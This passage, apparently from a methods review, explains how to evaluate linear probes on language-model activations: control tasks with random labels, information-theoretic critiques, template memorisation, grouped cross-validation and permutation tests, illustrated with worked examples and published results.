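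The difference-of-means probe already had little capacity, so PCA could not reduce it much. The probe's weight along each direction is the gap between the class means, and with balanced classes that gap is at most twice the standard deviation. A low-variance direction can therefore contribute very little to the probe's output, however well it separates the classes. In the example with directions A and B, a difference-of-means probe trained on 200 prompts would typically have an accuracy under 60 percent even before PCA, because the chance gap along A is much larger than the real gap along B.

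Yao and colleagues also trained logistic and hinge-loss probes (linear support vector machines) on 64 components, but they did not run the same comparison for them. They argued instead that the 64th component explains well under 1 percent of the variance and later ones even less. This leaves open whether the later components matter, because with 3,200 training examples there could be 3,135 of them, and at 0.02 percent each they would hold 63 percent of the variance. A trained probe can also use a direction that explains very little variance. Still, the logistic and hinge-loss probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter questions, so 64 components were enough for good performance, though possibly not for the best.

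In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how PCA affects a trained probe's performance. They fitted logistic probes with a ridge-type penalty to activations from Llama-3-8B, using 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts for each of 16 datasets. They reduced each layer's 4,096 dimensions to 100 principal components computed from the training activations. They report that performance with and without PCA was "nearly identical".

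Reducing the data from 4,096 dimensions to 100 greatly reduced the probe's capacity. A linear probe can separate 1,500 texts in general position under any labelling in 4,096 dimensions, but by Cover's count it can do so for fewer than one in 10²⁹⁰ labellings in 100 dimensions. If the probe's held-out performance had depended on the extra dimensions, it should have changed noticeably. But the full-dimensional probe also had a penalty, so the comparison does not show how an unpenalised probe would have done.

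PCA also preserved the signal easily in this task. Quaremba and colleagues found that, for Wikipedia articles, the first two components visibly separated human and machine text from layer 6 onwards. Their probes came close to peak performance with 10 to 100 training texts, and repeating that experiment without PCA showed the same pattern. The same reduction might discard a concept that differs more subtly between the two sets.

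### Confounds with high variance

Penalties and PCA both favour directions in which the activations vary widely. A confound that lies along such a direction will remain available to the probe, and a penalty can make the probe rely on it more.

In the earlier example with five singular values, the widest direction might track length and the narrowest politeness. If the labels have equal components along both, length and politeness contribute equally to the unpenalised probe's fit. At λ = 1, the factors are 0.990 and 0.200, so length accounts for 83 percent of their combined contribution. At λ = 25, it accounts for 99 percent. This change would not show up in held-out accuracy if the test prompts had the same link between length and politeness, and tuning on validation accuracy could well select the stronger penalty.

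The rhetorical-question probes show something similar in real text. Yao and colleagues ranked the Reddit passages using two difference-of-means directions, one from the Reddit data and one from the Twitter data. The top 1 percent averaged 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction, compared with 58.5 across all passages. Length may be partly a genuine cue, since they found that the Reddit direction favoured questions inside extended arguments. But the top 1 percent is only about ten passages, and the study did not control for length.

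The probes transferred between the two datasets with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8, even though their directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Of the passages that ranked in the top fifth along either direction, often less than 20% did so along both. Reducing the activations to 64 components did not produce a single "rhetorical" direction.

The source of the texts is another likely confound. Quaremba and colleagues mapped activations into two dimensions with t-SNE, a nonlinear method that places similar points close together, and found that texts from different domains formed separate regions, as did texts from different generators. If a researcher took all her human texts from one domain and all her machine texts from another, PCA would probably keep the difference between domains along with any difference in authorship.

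Tuning a penalty can therefore improve accuracy on weak signals and make the probe's direction steadier. The machine-text ablation shows that a probe can perform well on held-out data without thousands of dimensions. But neither result identifies which property the probe detects, because a smaller probe may fit less noise and still detect length, topic or source.

### Random subspaces

PCA both reduces the number of dimensions and selects those with the most variance. To test the effect of the number alone, a researcher can instead project the activations onto k random directions, chosen independently of the activations and labels. Alain and Bengio did something similar when they gave each Inception v3 probe 1,000 random features, although these were individual coordinates rather than random directions.

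For the politeness prompts, she might draw 50 random directions, project the training and test activations onto them, and train the same probe as before. She would repeat this for perhaps 20 draws and rerun each one with coin-flip labels. If the probe still scores 98 percent on politeness for held-out prompts, it does not need all 4,096 dimensions to do so.

A lower score would be harder to interpret, because the projection also removes signal. On average, 50 random directions keep 50/4,096, or 1.2 percent, of the squared length of any fixed direction. If the spread within each class were equal in all directions, the signal-to-noise ratio would fall to about 11 percent of its original value. A ratio of 10, which gives an almost perfect AUROC, would fall to 1.1, which gives 0.78. Comparing this result with the result from 50 principal components would show how much of the signal lies in the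 high-variance directions.

Unlike PCA, which favours high-variance directions, random projection keeps the same average fraction of every direction, whether that direction carries politeness or length. A probe that relied on length before the projection can therefore still do so afterwards.

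## Control tasks: random labels for every word

Words recur in natural text, so if a word gets the same random label every time it appears, a probe can learn that label from the training sentences and apply it in the test sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses such labels to measure how easily a probe can succeed by memorising individual words.

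"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" probes ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. ELMo's first layer gives each word in a sentence a vector of 1,024 numbers. The text comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotations, whose training set has 39,832 sentences and about 950,000 words.

One task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. The other was dependency-edge prediction, in which the probe predicts which word each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked".

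Each task has a matching control task. For tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random for every word in the vocabulary, in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of that word. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it might always be an adverb. For dependencies, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

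### Why held-out accuracy exceeds chance

Suppose "dog" is randomly assigned the tag "adverb" and occurs 30 times in the training sentences. Its 30 vectors differ because ELMo mixes in the context, but they all contain information about the word itself. Training adjusts the probe's weights until "adverb" gets the highest score for most of these vectors. When "dog" appears in a test sentence, its vector resembles the earlier ones, so the probe correctly predicts "adverb".

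A probe can't learn the label of a word that never occurred in training, because each word's label was drawn separately. The highest expected accuracy on the control task is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus the share that don't but are guessed correctly. If 97 percent of the test words occur in the training text and guessing is right for a tenth of the others, the highest expected accuracy is 97.3 percent.

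Shuffling labels item by item, as Mishra and colleagues did, removes this effect, and the expected accuracy falls to chance. This check can expose some evaluation errors, such as choosing the best of many layers on the test items, but it can't measure how much a probe gains from recognising words it has already seen.

A linear probe could not memorise the labels of 950,000 examples if each example were labelled at random separately. With two labels, Cover's separating capacity in 1,024 dimensions is 2,050 examples. The probe can do well on the control task only because the vectors come in groups that share a label.

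### Accuracy and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one hidden layer (MLP-1) or two (MLP-2). For dependencies, the simplest probe was bilinear, which means it scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their coordinates. In the table, "dropout" means randomly setting 40 percent of the probe's inputs, and of any hidden units, to zero during training. "Tuned" means the settings Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for high selectivity.

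| Setting | Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependencies | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Default | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Default | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Dropout | Linear / bilinear | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dropout | MLP-1 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
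| Dropout | MLP-2 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Tuned | Linear / bilinear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Tuned | MLP-1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Tuned | MLP-2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

With default settings, the linear probe and MLP-1 were almost equally accurate at part-of-speech tagging, but MLP-1 was more than 20 points better at learning random tags. MLP-1's tagging accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors have a structure matching parts of speech. Even the linear probe got 71.2 percent of the random tags right, which shows how much a linear probe can memorise.

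The control task measures what a probe could do by memorising, but a probe trained on real tags may not need to memorise much. More than 4.5 points of MLP-1's accuracy may therefore be genuine, even though its selectivity is 4.5. The two tasks' selectivities also aren't comparable, because the dependency control has only three rules and always guessing the same one is right about a third of the time. MLP-1's negative selectivity there means only that its accuracy was slightly higher on the control task than on the real one.

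### What each restriction did

Limiting the rank worked best for tagging. A linear probe of rank 10 has to compute its 45 tag scores from 10 weighted sums of the coordinates. The equivalent limit for an MLP is a hidden layer of 10 units instead of 1,000. For MLP-1, this cut control accuracy from 92.8 to 80.6 percent but lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points. Nouns have enough in common for one rule to cover many of them, whereas each word's random tag has to be learned separately.

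Weight decay, which penalises large weights as ridge regression does, was most useful for dependencies. It raised MLP-1's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Only a narrow range of penalties gave good results on both measures.

Dropout, at the time the most popular way to restrain a probe, slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on tagging. But it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and also improved its accuracy. The weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose for the same probe gave a much smaller gain.

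Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences raised selectivity for tagging. Part of this increase is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer distinct words, which lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach on the control task. On dependencies, smaller training sets lowered accuracy too much to be useful. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging but made the MLPs more selective on dependencies.

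### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gives better tagging accuracy than its second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same for linear probes (97.2 percent against 96.6 percent). But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. They suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer and strongly predicts part of speech.

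They also probed a recurrent network with random weights, running on ELMo's word embeddings. The probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy, only 0.3 points below the trained second layer, with a selectivity of 20.6. The difference in selectivity suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network, even though training seems to have added almost nothing to the second layer when judged by accuracy alone. The pattern is less clear for dependencies, where the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on the second layer (6.2) than on the first (6.7).

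### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a label T and a representation R,

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. H(T|R) can't be computed directly, but a probe's expected log loss is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so weakening the probe on purpose only makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a representation that encodes a structure and a probe that has learned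 the task.

A network computes its representation from the sentence, so the representation can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the two contain the same amount. In the politeness example, activations that preserve the prompt also preserve its politeness, because anyone can see from the prompt whether it is polite. A network with random weights would preserve the same amount of information, as long as it also kept all prompts distinct.

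Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline but reject random labels for that purpose. The control task gives "love" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a task about language. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in training and, for a new word, guesses the most common tag. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memory is a large part of knowing a language.

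Hewitt and Liang also disagree with Pimentel and colleagues about the errors of flexible probes. Hewitt and Liang noticed that MLP-1 often tagged "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and that the linear probe did so less often. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate cues for plurals and names in a way that ELMo's representation does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead.

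Their own baseline replaces each vector with one that depends only on the word, such as a fastText embedding, and they measure how many bits of information about the label the full vector adds. For multilingual BERT, an early transformer, the gain on tagging was positive in only five of eleven languages and never exceeded 9 percent of the label's uncertainty. On dependency labels, the gain was positive in all eleven languages, with a maximum of 12 percent in English. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent if the control is randomised, so this part of the dispute may matter less than it seems.

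The mutual-information argument is sound, but it is about how much information the vectors contain, not how easily a linear probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and none about the network. Networks could differ in how easy the information is to extract, a notion the paper leaves for others to define. For Turkish tagging, the measured gain from BERT was −0.13 bits, although in theory it can't be negative. This could happen because a probe with limited data could use the simple word embeddings more easily than BERT's vectors. A linear probe tests one specific kind of easy extraction, and selectivity roughly indicates how much better it works for the real labels than for random ones.

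### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) keep the random labels but measure description length instead. This is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver when both have the activations but only the sender has the labels. The description length is short if a probe can predict the labels well after little training.

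In online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Neither side has a trained probe for the first block, so each of its labels costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total is

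L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Take 16 examples with two possible labels, sent in blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8. To keep the sums simple, suppose the probe assigns the same probability to every correct label within a block.

| Block | Real labels: probability | Bits | Random labels: probability | Bits |
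|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 examples | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 examples | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 4 examples | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 8 examples | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 3.8 | | 7.5 |

The probe predicts real and random labels equally well on the last block, so its accuracy there would not distinguish them. The random labels still take twice as many bits to encode because the probe took longer to learn them.

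Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with the same data and the default MLP-2 probe. On the first layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits to encode and the random ones took 515, although the accuracies were only about six points apart. On the second layer, they took 115 and 717. A variational code, which also counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

Voita and Titov's most striking case is the layer below, where each word has a fixed embedding that ignores context. Accuracy there was 93.7 percent on real tags and 96.3 percent on random ones, but the real tags had the shorter code, 173 kilobits against 302. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A fixed embedding determines a word's random tag, but it can't determine whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular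 sentence. The higher accuracy on random tags correctly reflects this, so Voita and Titov's claim that accuracy is wrong here seems too strong. The longer code reflects how much harder the random tags are to learn.

Voita and Titov accept random labels as a useful comparison, but they reject the difference in accuracy as the measure and see no need to tune a probe for selectivity. Their own measure partly reflects mutual information, because the information in the representation limits how far any probe can compress the labels. Unlike mutual information, it also counts the effort needed to find the pattern.

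### Which unit gets the random label

Researchers building a control task must choose which items share a label. That choice determines what kind of memorising the control can measure.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, gave each distinct word form one random label, so "walk" and "walked" could get different ones. They probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and for its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. Inflection had a selectivity of about 0.4 to 0.6 in most models and layers. Lexeme accuracy was 0.8 to 1.0 in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. In BERT Base's lowest layer, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.934 on inflection, with a selectivity of 0.348, and 0.858 on lexemes, with a selectivity of 0.094.

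Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations account for most of the early lexeme accuracy. But the lexeme task closely resembles its control. Nearly every word form belongs to one lexeme, so a probe that memorises a label for each form can do well on both. Low selectivity is therefore almost inevitable and doesn't show that a model fails to represent lexemes. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflections, which makes the lexeme and inflection tasks hard to compare. Linear probes were generally more selective than MLPs, as with ELMo, though the reverse was true for several models in Turkish.

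Word forms would be the wrong unit for assigning random labels if a probe could succeed by recognising where in a text an activation comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced this problem with reasoning chains, the steps a model writes out before it answers. They copied the activation at each token of a chain into a second run, in which the same model had to answer immediately. If the second run gave the correct answer, they labelled the activation "recovering". Linear probes predicted this label on unseen questions with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.796 for Qwen-2.5-7B, across 25 sets of reasoning questions.

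Activations early in a chain are recovering more often than later ones, so a probe might only be reading the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can predict it for new questions only by working out the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true share of recovering activations, but the link to particular questions is gone.

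For Llama, the origin control had an AUROC of 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552, which gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284. The within-position result is more informative because a linear probe may struggle to fit an arbitrary label for every position, even if it can easily use a gradual decline from early to late positions. The within-position AUROC of 0.552 indicates that the real decline helps the probe only a little. The control probes reused the penalty that had worked best for the real labels, which may have lowered their AUROCs slightly.

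Shuffling within positions also breaks any link between the labels and the question. If some questions are easy and most of their activations are labelled recovering, a probe could score well by detecting easy questions, and that accuracy would count towards selectivity. The within-position control preserves the real relation between position and label, so it can measure position as a natural confound, but it covers only this confound, which Mehrafarin and Konstas had identified in advance.

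### Confounds that random labels do not have

In the original control task, a word's random tag is unrelated to its spelling, its length or the topic of the sentence, while its real tag is often related to them. Many English words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, for instance, and a probe could use that ending to tag words it has never seen. This would raise accuracy on the real task but not on the control task, so it would raise selectivity. Description length has the same weakness, because a confound that is easy to learn gives a short code.

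For tagging, a suffix is at least a linguistic cue, but in the politeness example the confound could be prompt length. Suppose the polite prompts are all longer than the blunt ones, and the probe detects only length and scores 98 percent on held-out templates. With control labels assigned by one coin flip per template, it scores about 50 percent. Its selectivity is 48 points, the same as for a probe that detects politeness equally well.

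## Prompts built from templates, and cross-validation by group

A probe can memorise templates much as it memorises words in a control task. This matters most when researchers write their own prompts, because one template may supply dozens of examples, usually all with the same label. A calculation with invented data shows how large the effect can be when the activations carry no information about any concept.

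### Twenty templates with random labels

Suppose a researcher fills each of 20 templates with the same 20 city names, which makes 400 prompts. The activation for template i and city j is

x_ij = t_i + e_ij.

Each of the 4,096 coordinates of the template vector t_i is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The item noise e_ij has a standard deviation of 0.5 per coordinate. She then picks ten templates at random and labels their prompts +1 and all other prompts −1.

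In random five-fold cross-validation, the training folds contain about 16 of each template's 20 prompts. Averaging removes most of the item noise, so the difference-of-means probe is

w ≈ (1/10) Σₖ yₖtₖ.

Leaving out the offset, a held-out prompt from template i has the score

w·x_ij ≈ yᵢ‖tᵢ‖²/10 + (1/10) Σ_{k≠i} yₖ tₖ·tᵢ + w·e_ij.

The squared length of a template vector is about 4,096, so the prompt's own template contributes about +410 or −410 to its score, always with the correct sign. The other 19 templates are nearly perpendicular to it, and their combined contribution has a standard deviation of only 28. The item noise has a standard deviation of 14. A typical score is therefore about 13 standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, and held-out accuracy is nearly 100 percent.

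Accuracy would still be about 99 percent if the item noise had a standard deviation of 4, giving it 16 times the variance of the template part. Neither a stronger penalty nor PCA would help, because both favour high-variance directions, which here include the template directions.

Now suppose she holds out four whole templates, two with each label, and trains on the other 16. The term of 410 disappears because w no longer contains the test template's vector. The new template's average score has a standard deviation of about 32, and the score's sign is unrelated to the template's label, so the expected accuracy is 50 percent. Typically, about nine in ten of the 20 prompts from one template still land on the same side. The accuracy therefore varies more like that of 20 independent guesses than 400, and a single random labelling can easily give 40 or 60 percent.

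### The gap in real activations

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this gap for prompts grouped by source. The probes had to distinguish malicious prompts, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training, from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. For a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. This means the share of malicious-harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

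After Fomin merged two near-identical datasets, 17 groups remained, 11 of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. In those 11, recognising the dataset is enough to know the label. But accuracy was also much lower in some mixed datasets when the probe had not trained on other prompts from the same dataset. In one where half the prompts were malicious, it was 25 points lower.

Memorisation explains only part of the gap. A held-out dataset may contain kinds of attack that the other 16 lack, which makes the task harder for any probe. The figure of 0.912 also pools results from 17 separately trained probes, whose scores may be on different scales.

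The groups can be much smaller than datasets. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained an MLP probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answers were right on ScientistQA, which asks the model to choose between two people who might fit a description. On questions where Llama knew the relevant facts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split, and 0.765 when all questions about the same person were kept on the same side of the split. On the full question set, the figures were 0.808 and 0.626.

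The exact gap is uncertain because the paper's text gives slightly different grouped values from its table (0.730 and 0.646), and because the random figures come from single splits while the grouped ones come from five-fold cross-validation. The gap is large with either set of grouped values. A detector based largely on how the model's preferences shift when keywords are removed lost less than one point on the questions with known facts. This suggests that the MLP probe was relying on facts about particular people.

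Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors in reasoning traces. For Qwen2.5-3B, AUROC was 0.995 with an ordinary split and 0.996 when all variants of a problem stayed in one fold. If a problem's variants include both correct and corrupted traces, recognising the problem does not help a probe much in detecting the errors.

Holding out whole datasets is an older practice in research on truth probes. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an early study of Llama-2-13b-chat, trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets and tested how well they transferred. On average, the best one reached 92.8 percent of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. This ratio can overstate how well a probe transfers. If the best probe trained on a dataset is only 60 percent accurate, a coin flip, which is 50 percent accurate,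 still reaches 83 percent of that accuracy.

### When a leak lowers the score

Training examples that nearly match a test item but have the opposite label can also mislead a probe, as may have happened with the CounterFact statements. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect when a passage contradicts the known answer to a question. The examples came in pairs that differed only in whether the passage contained the right name or a substitute. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. At layer 8, accuracy was 24 percent, far below chance. It rose to 56 percent when both versions were kept on the same side of the split.

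*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects two earlier probes that predicted which of two replies people preferred. In both cases, information about reply pairs leaked between the training and test sets, which raised one probe's accuracy and lowered the other's. The first probe read the difference Δ between the two replies' activations, and the data listed every pair twice, as +Δ with one label and −Δ with the other. A linear probe without an offset that classifies +Δ correctly also classifies −Δ correctly. Accuracy was 84.5 percent when the split could separate the two copies of a pair and about 57 to 61 percent when it kept them together. The second probe scored each reply separately. For 74 percent of its test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label, and accuracy was only 21.75 percent.

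These effects can also cancel out. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) studied predictions of the next act in a dialogue. Allowing turns from the same dialogue on both sides of the split moved the results in opposite directions, depending on whether the act continued or changed. One classifier's overall score fell on two collections of dialogues and rose on a third. Similar scores under random and grouped splits are therefore weak evidence that there is no leak. It is safer to count the groups with members on both sides of the split and confirm that there are none.

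### Choosing the groups

A group should contain all the rows from the same source item, such as a template, question, person or document. Paraphrases belong in the same group, and so do minimal pairs, which differ only in a word or phrase, even when their labels differ. A random split of the rows will almost always put members of the same group in both the training and test sets. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) calculates that if each question has ten answers and a quarter of the answers go to the test set, a question appears in both sets with probability 0.944. For a template with 20 prompts and a fifth of them in the test set, the probability is 0.988.

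Prompts can be related in more than one way, so groups can overlap. One solution, which *Gate AI* (2026) uses for security prompts, is to merge any groups that share a member. If prompts A and B share a template and B is a paraphrase of C, all three go in the same fold.

Merging fails when every template is combined with every city, because all 400 prompts then fall into one group. Grouping by template is enough if each city appears equally often with both labels. If the label also depends on the city, as it would for true and false statements about places, the researcher can hold out both templates and cities. She trains on 16 templates with 16 cities, which gives 256 prompts, and tests on the other four templates with the other four cities. The 128 prompts that pair a training template with a test city, or the reverse, go unused in that round. After 25 rounds she has tested all 400 prompts.

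A random split can also inflate a probe's score when activations come from the same text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models long sequences from random processes with hidden states, and trained probes to predict the probabilities of those states. Neighbouring positions have similar probabilities, so a random split places test positions between similar training positions. The median R², the share of variance that the probe explains, was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 on sequences that were new to the probe. The drop was larger for Qwen3.5-9B on one of the harder processes, where R² fell from 0.88 to 0.74 on new sequences, and to 0.64 when the probe was trained on one block of positions and tested on later ones.

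*Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes to recognise 35 categories of token from the weights that Pythia-160M uses to produce its output. Keeping variants of the same token, such as capitalised and lower-case forms, on the same side of the train-test split lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841, but one category dropped to chance (0.500). The earlier success on that category had come entirely from having variants of the same token on both sides of the split.

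The folds should also have similar proportions of each label. If one fold contains four positive templates and no negative ones, six positive and ten negative templates remain for training. A probe that leans towards the more common training label will do badly on that fold for reasons unrelated to leakage. *Gate AI* balanced its folds after finding that unbalanced ones had distorted its estimate of leakage. In scikit-learn, StratifiedGroupKFold keeps groups intact and balances the labels as far as it can, whereas basic GroupKFold ignores the labels.

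### What to fit inside the training folds

Every step that learns from data, including standardisation and PCA, should use only the training templates, although the leakage from those two is often small.

Choosing a penalty or layer matters more because the choice is based on accuracy. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none with any information about the label. If the probe's results on 20 held-out templates were 20 fair coin flips, independent from layer to layer, the best layer's accuracy would average about 73 percent. Results from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias would be smaller, but a researcher who picks the best layer on the test templates and reports its score still gets a score that is too high.

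Nested cross-validation avoids this. In each round, the researcher:

1. sets aside four templates, two with each label, as the outer test set;
2. divides the other 16 into four inner folds of four templates;
3. tries every combination of layer and penalty on the inner folds, refitting the standardisation and PCA each time;
4. retrains the best combination on all 16 templates and tests it once on the four she set aside.

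The inner folds used to select the penalty also have to keep all prompts from the same template together, as they do in *Learning to Read Out*. In the example with random labels, an inner split by prompt would give nearly every penalty a perfect score, and any differences would favour the penalty that works best for recognising familiar templates.

Choosing a layer with grouped splits does not guarantee that it will work on a different kind of data. On Yen's paired examples, held-out accuracy was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, with both versions of each example kept on the same side of the split. But when the probes had to tell recalled years from copied ones in model-written claims, AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. The 0.98 has to be judged against random directions at layer 28, 95 percent of which scored between 0.09 and 0.91.

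### Counting templates instead of prompts

If prompts in the same template have correlated scores, the effective sample size for an average score is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template and ρ is the correlation within a template. In the example with random labels, two prompts from the same held-out template have a correlation of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The effective sample size is 400/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 25. Even with ρ = 0.5 it would be only 38, and writing more fillings for the same templates would hardly increase it.

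*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows that using a single template per class can be misleading. A probe trained to separate one memorised text from one control text scored 100 percent on every model, but it had learned only the tokens in those texts, not anything about memorisation. The paper corrected this by training on many source texts and testing on a held-out text, with 24 memorised variants and 24 control variants.

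Significance tests also need to treat the template as the unit. In a permutation test, the researcher repeatedly reassigns the labels at random, reruns the whole procedure and records the accuracy, then counts how often a random labelling does as well as the real one. Each time, she must give all prompts from a template the same new label and rebuild the folds to keep the labels balanced.

Shuffling individual prompts makes chance results look much less variable than they are. With 400 independent guesses, accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so 62 percent would be almost five standard deviations above chance. With 20, the standard deviation is 11 points, so 62 percent is only about one standard deviation above chance.

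The number of balanced relabellings depends on the number of templates. Reversing every label gives the same accuracy, so at least two relabellings, the original labelling and its reverse, always match the real result.

| Templates per label | Balanced relabellings | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

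With three templates per label, no result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however many prompts there are. With ten per label, there are 184,756 relabellings, and a random sample of them is usually enough. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 200 shuffles per layer for a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 prompts, and repeated its nested selection of the penalty in each shuffle. A researcher who searches across layers should record the best layer's score in every shuffle and compare her own best score with those, as Yen did across 21 layers.

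To compute confidence intervals, she can draw 20 templates with replacement, take all the prompts from each one drawn, recompute the accuracy, and repeat. Suppose the probe classifies every prompt correctly in 16 templates and every prompt wrongly in the other four. Accuracy is 80 percent, with a standard error of about 9 points if she resamples templates but only 2 if she resamples prompts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples questions, because several answers to one question are not independent. Resampling templates this way leaves the trained probes fixed, so it does not capture how much they would change with different training templates.

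Resampling by group makes little difference when the groups are small. In one of Yen's comparisons, the 67 positive claims concerned 63 different people. The 95 percent interval for AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 with resampling by person and 0.863 to 0.940 with resampling by claim.

### Features that a whole class shares

A probe can still pass the grouped test by reading a feature that every template in one class shares. Suppose every positive template in the example ends with a question mark, which adds the same vector q to all of its activations. If q is a quarter as long as a template vector, a difference-of-means probe will correctly classify more than 99 percent of prompts from unseen templates. The accuracy would be the same if q represented politeness or greater length. To distinguish politeness from question marks, the researcher needs polite templates without question marks and blunt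 ones with them.

A text classifier can reveal this problem without using any activations. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested one that used only the counts of 725 words, on a set of 400 prompts. When prompts with the same body were kept in the same fold, its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels and 0.595 for length alone. A high probe score on these prompts would therefore be weak evidence of anything beyond their wording or format.

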